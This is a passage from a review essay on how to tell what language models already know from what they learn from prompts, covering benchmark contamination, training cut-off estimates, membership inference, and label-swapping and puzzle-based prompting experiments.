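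If the score is used to measure the ability to learn, unequal practice is a problem even when the practice produced real skill. A model trained on a million solved sums may add better than one trained on a thousand, even if it learns more slowly.

A model's scores before and after practice can both be useful. Wang and Heckel tested Google's Gemma-3-1B on diagnosing patients from their records. It got 21.9 percent right as released, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3 percent after they applied their equal-practice method. The first score is relevant to a hospital that would use the model as released, and the second to a team deciding which model to train further. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction and present equal practice as a complement to ordinary testing.

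Leaderboards complicate this because developers choose how much practice to give their models. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this choice as a game in which each developer can spend resources to raise its score on a benchmark. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one would gain by preparing a little more while the others' choices stay the same. If the evaluator fine-tunes every model before testing it, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, where the ranking matches the models' underlying quality. This is a good argument for equal practice on public leaderboards, though evaluators would need a way to fine-tune models whose weights are secret.

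Comparing models after equal practice shows what they can do once fine-tuning has changed their weights, but not how much they learned from their prompts. The practice also makes their prior knowledge more equal by adding a lot of it, so a model that has just practised 600,000 maths problems probably has little left to learn from five demonstrations.

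## What can dates, public counts and recited examples show about a closed model?

Outsiders can compare a closed model's scores on older and newer items, ask it to recite test material, and use public counts to estimate what its training data contained. They can't give it the same practice as other models because its weights are secret.

Li and Flanigan combined several such methods in what they call the first systematic study of task contamination. They tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven with open weights, on 16 datasets where the model chooses a label, such as whether a film review is positive. They also used Spider, a dataset of questions that the model turns into database queries.

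| Method | What the researcher does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training data inspection | Searches the training data for solved examples of the task | Models with published training data |
| Task example extraction | Asks the model to write examples of the task | Models trained to follow instructions |
| Membership inference | Checks whether the model's answers match the dataset's word for word | Tasks with free-form answers |
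| Comparison by date | Compares scores on datasets from before and after the model's training data was collected | Any model with a known collection date |

Li and Flanigan expect comparison by date to catch most contamination but raise false alarms, because scores can differ for other reasons. They expect the other three methods to raise few false alarms but miss much of the contamination. For example, they found solved film-review examples in the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, an open model, but Alpaca did not produce any when asked.

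### Older and newer datasets

The 12 models and 16 datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 of them, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in 56 it came out afterwards. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without demonstrations. Half of the 56 newer pairs came from the four models with the oldest training data, so weaker models could explain part of this difference. But it also appeared when the researchers compared each model's own results on older and newer datasets.

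In five of the 56 newer pairs, the model could write examples of the task. In the other 51, only one model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models can hardly do few-shot classification without earlier practice, because many of the failures reveal little about learning. Fairseq MoE, one of the open models, scored 0.1 percent with demonstrations on a news dataset where the majority baseline was 50.7 percent. Random guessing would have done far better, so the model was probably not giving valid labels. On FOMC, a set of statements from the US central bank, an early GPT-3 model scored 54.4 percent, 5 points above the baseline, but with only 496 test items that lead was not statistically significant.

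To check that newer datasets weren't just harder, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They also found no relationship between a dataset's release year and how well models performed after fine-tuning on it (R² = 0.001). This shows that the newer tasks were no harder to learn from a full training set, but they could still be harder to learn from a few demonstrations. The older datasets include film reviews, while the newer ones include legal wills and metaphors in headlines. A model's training may have covered wills less than films, even if it included no examples of either task.

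The researchers also argue that general training in following instructions can't explain the GPT-3 models' progress, because scores rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 on datasets from before 2021 but fell on newer ones. But the average on the seven newer datasets fell only without demonstrations, from 46.0 to 40.8 percent. With demonstrations, it rose from 47.9 to 53.4 percent, which fits a general improvement better.

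Faulty items can also make a newer benchmark look harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. If a model scores lower on SWE-Bench Pro, contamination of the older benchmark is only one possible reason.

Comparison by date is more convincing when there is a simple way to tell how hard the newer items are. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the NASDAQ index's values for 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. Its typical error was 0.07 percent for 2020 and 1.30 percent for 2022, which was after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20 percent in 2022, so GPT-4 showed no forecasting skill on new data, and its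 accuracy for 2020 almost certainly came from memory.

### When does a model's knowledge end?

Comparing by date requires knowing when the training data ends, which is often unclear. The creators of FOMC tested GPT-3 models on their data before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cut-off may cover only pretraining, while developers may collect data on users' preferences later. It suggests using the model's release date as a safe upper limit, since the weights usually don't change after that.

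A model's knowledge can also end well before its stated cut-off date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. It measured the probability that various models assigned to each version, and took the month with the most probable text as the model's effective cut-off. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but their effective cut-off was in 2019. This happens because new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the usual methods for removing duplicates leave many near-copies of old pages.

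Different methods of finding a model's training cut-off can give dates years apart. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a declared cut-off of July 2024, an estimate of September 2023 from factual questions, and the model's own answer of September 2021. Estimates can also depend on how the questions are worded. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and found that most models with knowledge of the reform still gave outdated answers unless the question mentioned it. Questions that don't mention the reform would therefore put these models' cut-offs too early.

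Errors in a model's stated cutoff date usually make contamination harder to detect. If the training data ends before that date, some of the "older" items won't be in it. If the training data includes some later material, that material may contain some of the "newer" items. In both cases the two groups become more alike, so the difference in scores shrinks.

### Dates combined with popularity

If popularity helps only on items from before the cut-off, changes in difficulty are a less likely explanation. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested this on programming contest problems from Codeforces and on Project Euler, a collection of maths puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. They counted mentions of each problem's name or number in public GitHub repositories as a proxy for how often the problem appeared in training data.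 They estimated how GPT-4's success depended on this count, adjusting for how hard each problem is for people.

On Codeforces problems from before September 2021, GPT-4's cut-off, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5 percent. If GPT-4 was passing half of the test cases, that would be a gain of about one percentage point. After the cut-off, the estimated effect was zero. On Project Euler, the effect before the cut-off was 47.8 percent. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 later puzzles, so the count couldn't have made a difference there.

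This pattern is good evidence of contamination, but weaker than the statistics suggest. The analysis treats each test case as independent, although the cases for one problem all test the same program and tend to pass or fail together. Newer problems also had less time to collect mentions on GitHub, so their counts may be less informative. If the counts measure exposure, they should predict whether GPT-4 can recite details of a problem. But they didn't predict whether it could give a problem's title, and it was worse at giving the topic tags of popular problems.

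*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) provides similar evidence by comparing programming languages. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 52.0 to 32.8 percent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 percent in Scala on tasks from after its training cut-off. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the newer tasks were just harder, scores should probably have fallen in those languages too, although they had less room to fall.

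### Rewording can remove the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that whether accuracy drops after a model's training cut-off depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions based on maths and physics papers from a 26-month period. On average, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs.

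The researchers then took abstracts from the same collection of papers and blanked out important words for the models to fill in. This time, scores fell after the cut-off for all three models tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a similar set of abstracts, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Filling in a blank is easier for a model that remembers the abstract, whereas a multi-step question may share little of the abstract's wording.

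Rewording also removed the drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the problems published after their training cut-offs. The reworded problems had the same solutions, so if the newer ones were harder in themselves, they should have stayed harder. This makes a change in difficulty a less likely explanation for the original drop, although the rewording may have changed how difficult the problems were.

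Similar scores before and after the training cut-off don't show that a model is uncontaminated. The researchers used a method that estimates which training documents most affected an answer, and tested it on 40 papers that an OLMo 2 model was known to have been trained on. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents 77.5 percent of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5 percent of the time for the multi-step questions.

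### Asking a model for examples

When Li and Flanigan asked GPT-3 models to write examples of each of 16 tasks, later versions succeeded more often. Text-davinci-001 could do it for 3 tasks, text-davinci-002 for 7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13. Li and Flanigan see this as strong evidence that task contamination caused the models' rising scores.

However, they did not require the examples to match the dataset. A model that has learned what a positive film review is can invent one without having seen any solved examples, and a better model should be better at this. The test may therefore raise more false alarms than they assume. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote examples for two datasets published in 2023, although its training data was supposed to end in September 2021. Those examples could come from leaked data, but the model may also have made them up.

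Published training data gives more direct evidence that a model was trained on examples of a task, but it doesn't show how they affected the model's score. Vicuna, an open model built from LLaMA and fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, had 33 solved examples of one kind of reasoning task in its fine-tuning data. It scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE, a dataset of that kind. But Alpaca, also built from LLaMA, scored 24.2 points higher than LLaMA on a dataset that had no examples in Alpaca's fine-tuning data.

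On Spider, Li and Flanigan withheld the names of the database's tables and columns from the models. If a model's query still matched the reference answer exactly, they concluded that it had seen the dataset. Across the models, the number of exact matches correlated at 0.88 with accuracy when the names were given. (Their graph labels 0.88 as R², which would mean a correlation of 0.94.) This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a strong model might correctly guess that a question about singers needs a table called "singer", so stronger models could have both more matches and higher accuracy even without contamination. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't tell how much contamination raised the scores.

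Longer and more unusual passages are much harder to guess. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem.

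### Reciting tables

Tables of data suit recitation tests because many of their values can't be deduced. Bordt and colleagues used four such tests on six datasets that had been online since before 2021, including the Titanic's passenger list and measurements of iris flowers. Not every test was possible on every dataset.

| Test | What the model must produce | Datasets where GPT-4 showed memorization |
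|---|---|---|
| Header | The next rows after the start of the file | 6 of 6 |
| Row completion | The next row from a random place in the file | 4 of 6 |
| Feature completion | A missing value that is nearly unique, such as a name | 3 of 5 |
| First token | The beginning of the next row | 2 of 3 |

GPT-4 showed no memorization of five datasets that were new or had not been freely available. Bordt and colleagues treat a positive result as definitive evidence of memorization but a negative one as inconclusive. GPT-3.5, for instance, couldn't recite random rows of a dataset on Californian housing, but when given only the dataset's name and column headings, it generated new rows with realistic locations and much the same correlations as the real data.

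The researchers then measured how much memorization helped in a few-shot test. They showed GPT-4 twenty rows with answers, such as whether a passenger survived, and asked it to predict the answer for a new row. In another version they changed irrelevant digits, renamed columns and rounded numbers, which should hardly affect the difficulty. Average accuracy on five memorized datasets fell by about 6 points. Half of this drop came from the Titanic data, where accuracy fell from 96 to 80 percent. On the new datasets, these changes made little difference.

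GPT-4 still had much prior knowledge relevant to the new datasets. When the researchers replaced the column names with labels such as X1 and X2 and put all numbers on a common scale, its average accuracy on four of the five datasets fell from 69 to 55 percent. The 20 demonstrations still contained the same patterns, but GPT-4 could no longer apply prior knowledge about things like age, education and income. Bordt and colleagues conclude that much of its few-shot success on new datasets came from this general knowledge. Hiding the names did not have the same effect on the fifth dataset, which was about a fictional spaceship.

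GPT-4 could learn something from demonstrations alone. On artificial problems with two columns of numbers and 20 demonstrations, it did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but it fell behind as the number of columns grew. With eight columns, it kept improving up to 200 demonstrations but learned less from them than logistic regression did. Most of a model's score on a dataset can therefore come from prior knowledge even when the dataset is new and no recitation test shows that the model memorized it.

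### Was a particular text in the training data?

Membership inference usually means a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given text. The simplest tests check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. But a text can be probable because it is simple or full of common phrases. In stronger tests, researchers correct for this by training many similar models, called reference models, some with the text and some without. They then check which group the target model resembles more.

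Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to find out how well membership inference can work. They measured AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. With 128 reference models and realistic training, it stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

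The test worked better when a model saw each text more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. This suggests that a widely copied benchmark would be easier to detect than a text that appears once. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference also works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, and describes efforts to test whole collections of text instead of single items.

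An outsider can't train reference models for a closed system without its design and data, so only weaker tests are available. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for these tests, but Hayes and colleagues consider those results unreliable because the studies compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it. A test can tell the two groups apart by topic or vocabulary without detecting whether a text was in the training data. In controlled comparisons, the weaker tests often barely beat guessing.

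Even a perfect membership test would miss much of what affects a few-shot score. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data, such as a reworded benchmark item, may overlap heavily with texts inside it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their test detected a text and how easily they could get the model to recite it, so detection and recitation can give different results for the same item.

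### Public counts as stand-ins

When a corpus is closed, researchers can count terms in other sources, though the counts may not be similar. Tools such as infini-gram and WIMBD search open corpora. Roberts and colleagues note that a study of books used the number of web search results. Wikipedia page views are another option, but they measure how much people read about a subject, not how much they write about it. For programming languages, researchers can count public repositories.

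Open corpora differ in ways that affect the counts. As Cheng and colleagues describe, C4 comes from a single web crawl in April 2019 and leaves out pages containing code, so it will undercount programming terms. The Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia, while RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia's own site. Counts from the three are therefore more likely to agree on ordinary words than on function names or topics covered mainly in encyclopedias. Timing also introduces error, as when Roberts and colleagues counted GitHub mentions in 2023 for models whose training data ended in 2021.

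Such errors usually make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is. Suppose accuracy really rises by 10 points each time a term becomes ten times as frequent in the closed corpus. The researcher has only a proxy:

log(proxy count) = log(true count) + error

In classical measurement error, the error is random and unrelated to both the true count and accuracy. Suppose that 60 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the proxy count comes from true differences in frequency, and 40 percent from error. The slope the researcher finds is then:

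observed slope = 0.6 × 10 = 6 points

The slope shrinks because some terms have high proxy counts only by chance. If one term has ten times the proxy count of another, its true count is typically about four times as high (10^0.6), so the average difference in accuracy is 6 points instead of 10.

The correlation is also multiplied by the square root of 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.30 between frequency and accuracy would appear as 0.23. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher would need about 143 items, instead of the 85 needed for a correlation of 0.30.

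Adjusting for difficulty can shrink the observed slope further. If difficulty explains 30 percent of the variance in the proxy, and only through true frequency, the adjustment removes half of the true signal. That leaves 30 parts signal and 40 parts error, and the observed slope falls to 10 × 30/70, or about 4.3 points. Roberts and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, so their small effect on Codeforces may understate how much exposure helped.

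A researcher who knew that the share of true signal was 60 percent could divide the estimated slope of 6 by 0.6 to get the correct slope of 10, but nobody knows the share for a closed corpus. If two proxies were equally accurate and had independent errors, the correlation between their logarithms would equal that share. But most open corpora draw on the same web crawls and may have the same errors. If they do, their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are.

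A count of repositories can also overstate the effect of exposure. People may post more solutions to easy problems, so the count may partly measure how easy a problem is. It could then predict accuracy even if exposure had no effect.

For these reasons, a weak correlation between a public count and accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks prior knowledge. Even with exact counts, prior knowledge could go undetected, because accuracy can't vary with frequency when a model gets every item right.

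## Which prompting experiments separate known tasks from learned ones?

Public counts give a rough estimate of a closed model's prior knowledge. An evaluator can also change the prompt and measure the effect on the score, without access to the training data. The simplest change is to remove the demonstrations.

### The zero-shot baseline

Let A(k) be a model's accuracy with k demonstrations, as a fraction between 0 and 1. A(0) is then a first estimate of prior knowledge, and there are two common-sense ways to measure how much the demonstrations helped:

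gain = A(k) − A(0)

share of the room left = (A(k) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

If demonstrations raise one model's accuracy from 40 to 70 percent and another's from 80 to 95 percent, the first model gains twice as many points. But it closes only half of its gap to a perfect score (30/60), while the second closes three quarters (15/20).

The raw gain is unfair to a model that starts high, because it has little room to improve. Dividing the gain by the room left corrects for this, but the result is erratic when the starting score is near 100 percent. On a 500-item test, a rise from 95 to 96 percent is only five items but a fifth of the room left. If the answer key is wrong for some items, the model has less room to improve than its score implies.

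A large gain also doesn't mean that the model learned the task from the prompt. In two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's gain closed 12 percent of the gap between its starting score and a perfect score. On the puzzle with punctuation between the letters, its gain closed 64 percent of the gap, which fits the view that it learned the puzzle from the prompt. But GPT-J closed 88 percent of the gap in addition, where two demonstrations raised its score from 1.6 to 88.2 percent, although it already knew how to add.

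GPT-J's zero-shot score was therefore a bad estimate of its prior knowledge of the task. Without demonstrations, a model may continue a question with another question, answer in a full sentence, or use a label the scoring program doesn't accept. These all count as failures, even if the model could do the task. An evaluator can reduce the problem by listing the permitted answers in the prompt, or by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers instead of scoring the text the model generates.

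Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, found a correlation of 0.93 between zero-shot and few-shot scores across the different sizes of GPT-3. They cited this as a reason to use only zero-shot tests when choosing a design for BLOOM. Model size alone could produce the correlation, because larger versions of GPT-3 do better at most things with or without demonstrations, so it doesn't show that few-shot scores mostly reflect prior knowledge. Comparing many tasks within a single model would be more informative.

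### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations mainly show the model what kind of answer to give, they should help even when their answers are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model was tested both on predicting the label from the text and on predicting the text from each possible label. Most prompts had 16 demonstrations.

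Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In three of four further comparisons, demonstrations whose labels were all wrong kept 92 to 100 percent of the improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

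Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more than correct labels. When the researchers kept the random labels but replaced the texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores usually fell by another 3 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

Random labels therefore make a useful second baseline. If A_random(k) is the accuracy with k randomly labelled demonstrations, the gain splits into two parts:

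A(k) − A(0) = [A_random(k) − A(0)] + [A(k) − A_random(k)]

The first bracket is the improvement that needs no correct answers, and the second is the improvement that correct answers add. Suppose a model scores 40 percent with no demonstrations, 56 percent with random labels and 60 percent with correct ones. Then 16 of the 20 points of improvement can't come from learning which label goes with which text.

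Random labels can also mislead the model, which weakens this split. A model that follows the demonstrations closely may learn that labels are arbitrary, and so score lower than its prior knowledge allows. The second bracket then includes both this drop and the benefit of correct labels.

### Meaningless labels

Pan and colleagues added a test that works in the opposite direction. Instead of breaking the link between text and label, they kept the link and removed the label's meaning. They compared three conditions, shown here for film reviews:

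| Condition | A demonstration | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "A moving, funny film. The sentiment is positive" | Familiar wording, familiar labels and the correct pairing |
| Random | The same wording, with "positive" or "negative" chosen at random | Familiar wording and familiar labels |
| Abstract | "A moving, funny film. 1" | The pairing of reviews with symbols |

Even symbols used as labels can hint at the answer. Models associated 0 with negative reviews, so the researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt. The symbol 1 might mean positive in one prompt and negative in the next. A model that ignored the demonstrations could then do no better than guess.

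They ran all three conditions on 16 datasets, covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models were four sizes of GPT-3 and, from Meta, four of LLaMA and six of OPT, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

With random labels, average accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose to 32. Even the smallest models recognized the tasks to some extent. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5.

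With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they saw, while large models improved steadily as demonstrations were added. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but its performance with abstract labels stayed further below its performance with gold ones. Performance with abstract labels improved faster on sentiment than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

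Pan and colleagues conclude that small models can already recognize tasks and hardly improve at it with scale, while only large models can learn tasks from the prompt. With abstract labels, accuracy rises with model size, which is good evidence that large models used the pairing of inputs and labels. With random labels, accuracy stays flat, but this is weaker evidence about recognition, because larger models might recognize tasks better but also be misled more by the random labels, and the two effects could cancel out.

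The abstract condition also removes the wording that describes the task, along with the labels' meaning. A model might therefore do worse with abstract labels because the prompt leaves unclear which property of the text they refer to. For instance, if the angry reviews in a set are badly spelled and the polite ones are well spelled, 0 and 1 could refer to either the opinion or the spelling.

### Do random labels really do little harm?

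Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) argue in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that Min and colleagues underestimated how much the pairing of inputs with labels matters. Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

One study measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label, as well as accuracy. If random labels reduce that probability from 95 to 60 percent, accuracy on a two-way choice doesn't change, but the model has clearly responded to the labels. When a model could do a task better than guessing, random labels almost always reduced the probability.

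Correct labels helped most, compared with random labels, on tasks where the model was strong. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, they raised Llama 2 70B's average log-probability of the right answer by 0.80, which typically makes that answer about 2.2 times as probable (e^0.80). On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, the gain was only 0.04, which makes the right answer about 4 percent more probable.

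Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study found so little harm from random labels. It measured only accuracy-type scores, mostly used 16 demonstrations, and included just one model with more than 20 billion weights. Some models also performed close to chance on some tasks, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions, since both found that demonstrations can help without correct labels. But the later study gives better grounds for expecting correct labels to matter in strong models.

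The study also included a task that no model could have seen, built from private messages between two of the researchers. Models had to identify who wrote each message. The demonstrations were other messages labeled with the writer's name. All but one model beat guessing, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones.

Pretraining may teach a model how writers differ in general, such as in punctuation or slang, but it can't teach the model which habits belong to these two people, so the model must have learned that from the prompt. This is stronger evidence of task learning than replacing "positive" with 1, because the model had to learn what separated the two groups as well as their labels.

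### When demonstrations contradict prior knowledge

Swapping two labels makes the demonstrations contradict a model's prior knowledge. Kossen and colleagues labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and scored models on whether they followed the swap. Large models followed it more often than chance. But their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap.

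With neutral labels, the models learned "A for negative, B for positive" as easily as the reverse. They learned both more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the swapped ones, an order explained by a built-in preference for the normal labels. Telling the models that the labels were swapped helped at first, but made no difference once they had seen enough demonstrations.

The models also gave more weight to recent demonstrations. When half the prompt used normal labels and the other half used swapped ones, the models leaned towards whichever came last. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores by ordering the same demonstrations differently.

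Experiments on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, showed a similar conflict in grammar. The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* describes how researchers had it label each word's part of speech and pick out names of people and places. When they shuffled the labels, so that every noun might carry the label for verbs, for example, performance fell sharply. In many of its errors, the model gave the original label, which it could only have learned in pretraining. When they replaced the labels with whole numbers, performance fell much less.

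GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, so the researchers could search that dataset for the source of this knowledge. They found many solved examples of both tasks, with the same labels, in code repositories, scientific papers and online discussions. But replacing the dataset's abbreviation "PROPN" with "proper noun" hardly reduced performance, which suggests that the model's ability did not depend only on the particular labels in those examples.

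These results suggest that a model that fails to follow swapped labels may have learned the new rule but still answered according to the old one. Neutral symbols are therefore a fairer test of how fast a model learns than swapped labels, which are better for testing how strongly prior knowledge influences its answers.

### Is a new label a new task?

The main objection to abstract labels is that they leave the hard part of the task unchanged. A model that learned to recognize negative reviews in pretraining can classify the new review as negative, find a negative review among the demonstrations, and copy the symbol next to it. It learns only the category's symbol from the prompt.

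Wang and colleagues, whose experiments with quadratic functions are described earlier, built an artificial version of this procedure. Each input was a list of numbers. The weighted sum of the numbers, rounded down, determined the input's category, and a random offset determined which symbol stood for each category. To answer, a model had to compute the weighted sum and then find the right symbol in the prompt.

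The researchers trained three small models, each with a different number of label symbols. Only the model trained with the most symbols did well with ones it had never seen, so training on many labels can teach a model to handle new ones. But when the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a quadratic function, that model did no better than the others, even though the correct symbols were still in the prompt. It could attach new labels only to the kind of categories it had been trained on.

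Llama 3 8B showed the same contrast. It scored close to chance on the random word-sorting rule mentioned earlier, but did much better when the prompt kept repeating the same ten labeled words, so that it only had to find a word's earlier occurrence and copy the label that followed.

In a further test, Llama 3 8B had to carry out a familiar task and then spell the answer backwards. If the task is to give opposites, "hot" should produce "dloc", the reverse of "cold". The model was more likely to reverse the word it was given and answer "toh". Plain reversal is probably more common in training text than reversing an opposite, so Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models settle on the nearest familiar task.

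The objection is right about what abstract labels leave out, but finding similar examples and copying their labels is still a way of learning. This method, called nearest-neighbour classification, can learn a new rule from enough examples if it has a suitable measure of similarity. However, a language model already has its measure of similarity before it sees the examples. If that measure separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the model needs the examples for little more than matching labels to the two groups.

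The label test can still show that a model uses the pairing of texts with labels. A model that scores well above chance with freshly assigned symbols can't be relying only on separate lists of texts and labels, which is all that pure task recognition uses under Pan and colleagues' definition. If a model scores 90 percent with normal labels but close to chance with abstract ones, the demonstrations probably contributed little to the 90 percent beyond identifying the task.

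To test whether the model learned the category itself, the evaluator needs categories the model doesn't already have. The private messages come closer to meeting this requirement than the renamed film reviews.

### Removing the information needed for the answer

Another approach is to remove the information that a model is supposed to learn from. Puzzles from linguistics competitions suit this well. A typical one gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks for new translations. Contestants don't need to know the language, because the examples contain all the information required. If a model answers correctly without the examples, it must have guessed or already known the answer.

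The LingOly benchmark introduced this no-context test for puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated it on the benchmark's successor, *LingOly-TOO*. Without the necessary context, GPT-4o still answered 8 percent of the original questions correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 5 percent. Some of these answers were easy to guess, such as single digits. But GPT-4o also correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, which it could hardly have guessed.

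Prior knowledge can affect a model's full score even when its no-context score is low. A model might know too little Welsh to translate a sentence unaided, but enough to make the examples easier to understand. Subtracting the no-context score from the full score would therefore remove only part of the effect of prior knowledge.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used a finer version that removes one example at a time. For each example in a puzzle, they counted the questions that need a word found in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so that example has a count of 2. They deleted the example with the highest count from each of 53 puzzles, and in a separate condition deleted a random example instead.

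The models had instructions to answer "N/A" when the examples weren't sufficient. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 did this for 2, Gemini 3 Flash for 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30. The models had also refused the intact versions of many of these puzzles, so those refusals weren't responses to the missing example. Targeted deletion lowered Gemini's average score from 73.0 to 66.2 percent and the other two models' scores by about 2 points. Most questions didn't depend on the deleted example, so large drops were unlikely.

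Gemini scored as well or better on 21 of the 53 puzzles after a deletion that it had labeled as making the puzzle unsolvable. It scored better on seven of these, including a Cherokee puzzle on which its score rose from 70 to 90 percent. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that possible causes include memory of the published puzzles, knowledge of related languages, and inference from the remaining examples.

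Memory is a poor explanation for the improvements, since Gemini could have remembered the puzzle just as well before the deletion. Each version was run only once, so chance may explain some of the improvements. An unchanged score is ambiguous, because Gemini may already have been getting the affected question wrong. The count treats each written word as a unit, so it misses a stem that appears elsewhere with a different ending. The experiment is good for finding suspicious answers, but each one needs a follow-up before it counts as evidence of prior knowledge.

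### Changing the spelling or the rules

Khouja and colleagues disguised the language in each puzzle by swapping letters consistently throughout, so that the grammar stayed the same but the words no longer looked like the real language. Careless swaps could have destroyed the pattern a solver needs to find. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u, so the swaps had to keep such pairs of vowels together. The researchers wrote separate swapping rules for each of the 82 puzzles and made up to six disguised versions of each.

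The best scores fell from about 59 percent on the original puzzles to 48 percent on the disguised ones. With the context removed, the disguise lowered GPT-4o's score from 8 to 2 percent and Llama's from 5 to 3 percent, so it removed much of the benefit of prior knowledge.

Some of the fall in the models' scores might come from the strange spelling itself. To test this, the researchers gave six fairly easy puzzles to 172 people, who did 5.7 percent worse on the disguised versions. This result can't simply be subtracted from the models', because the puzzles were different and people don't read text as tokens. A disguised word may split into more tokens or more unusual ones, which could make its endings harder for a model to spot.

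Two other findings support the view that prior knowledge caused much of the fall. The fall was larger for languages with more written material available, where a model has more knowledge to lose. It also appeared on puzzles from the 2025 competition that hadn't yet been published, so memory of those puzzles can't be the only cause, and knowledge of a language can inflate a score even when the test items are new.

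*SynthWorlds* applies a similar idea to facts. It creates two collections of documents with the same network of relationships, one using real names and the other invented names. A question that requires following several links should be equally complex in both, but facts the model remembers about the real names can't help it with the invented ones. The difference in scores estimates how much those facts helped.

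Researchers can also keep a task's wording and change a rule. The sum 48 + 76 is 124 in ordinary base 10, but 135 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has a general method for addition should be able to use it in either base. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such variants counterfactual tasks. The study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 of them, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

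All the models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not they were asked to reason step by step, although they usually did better than chance. A separate check tested whether they understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance.

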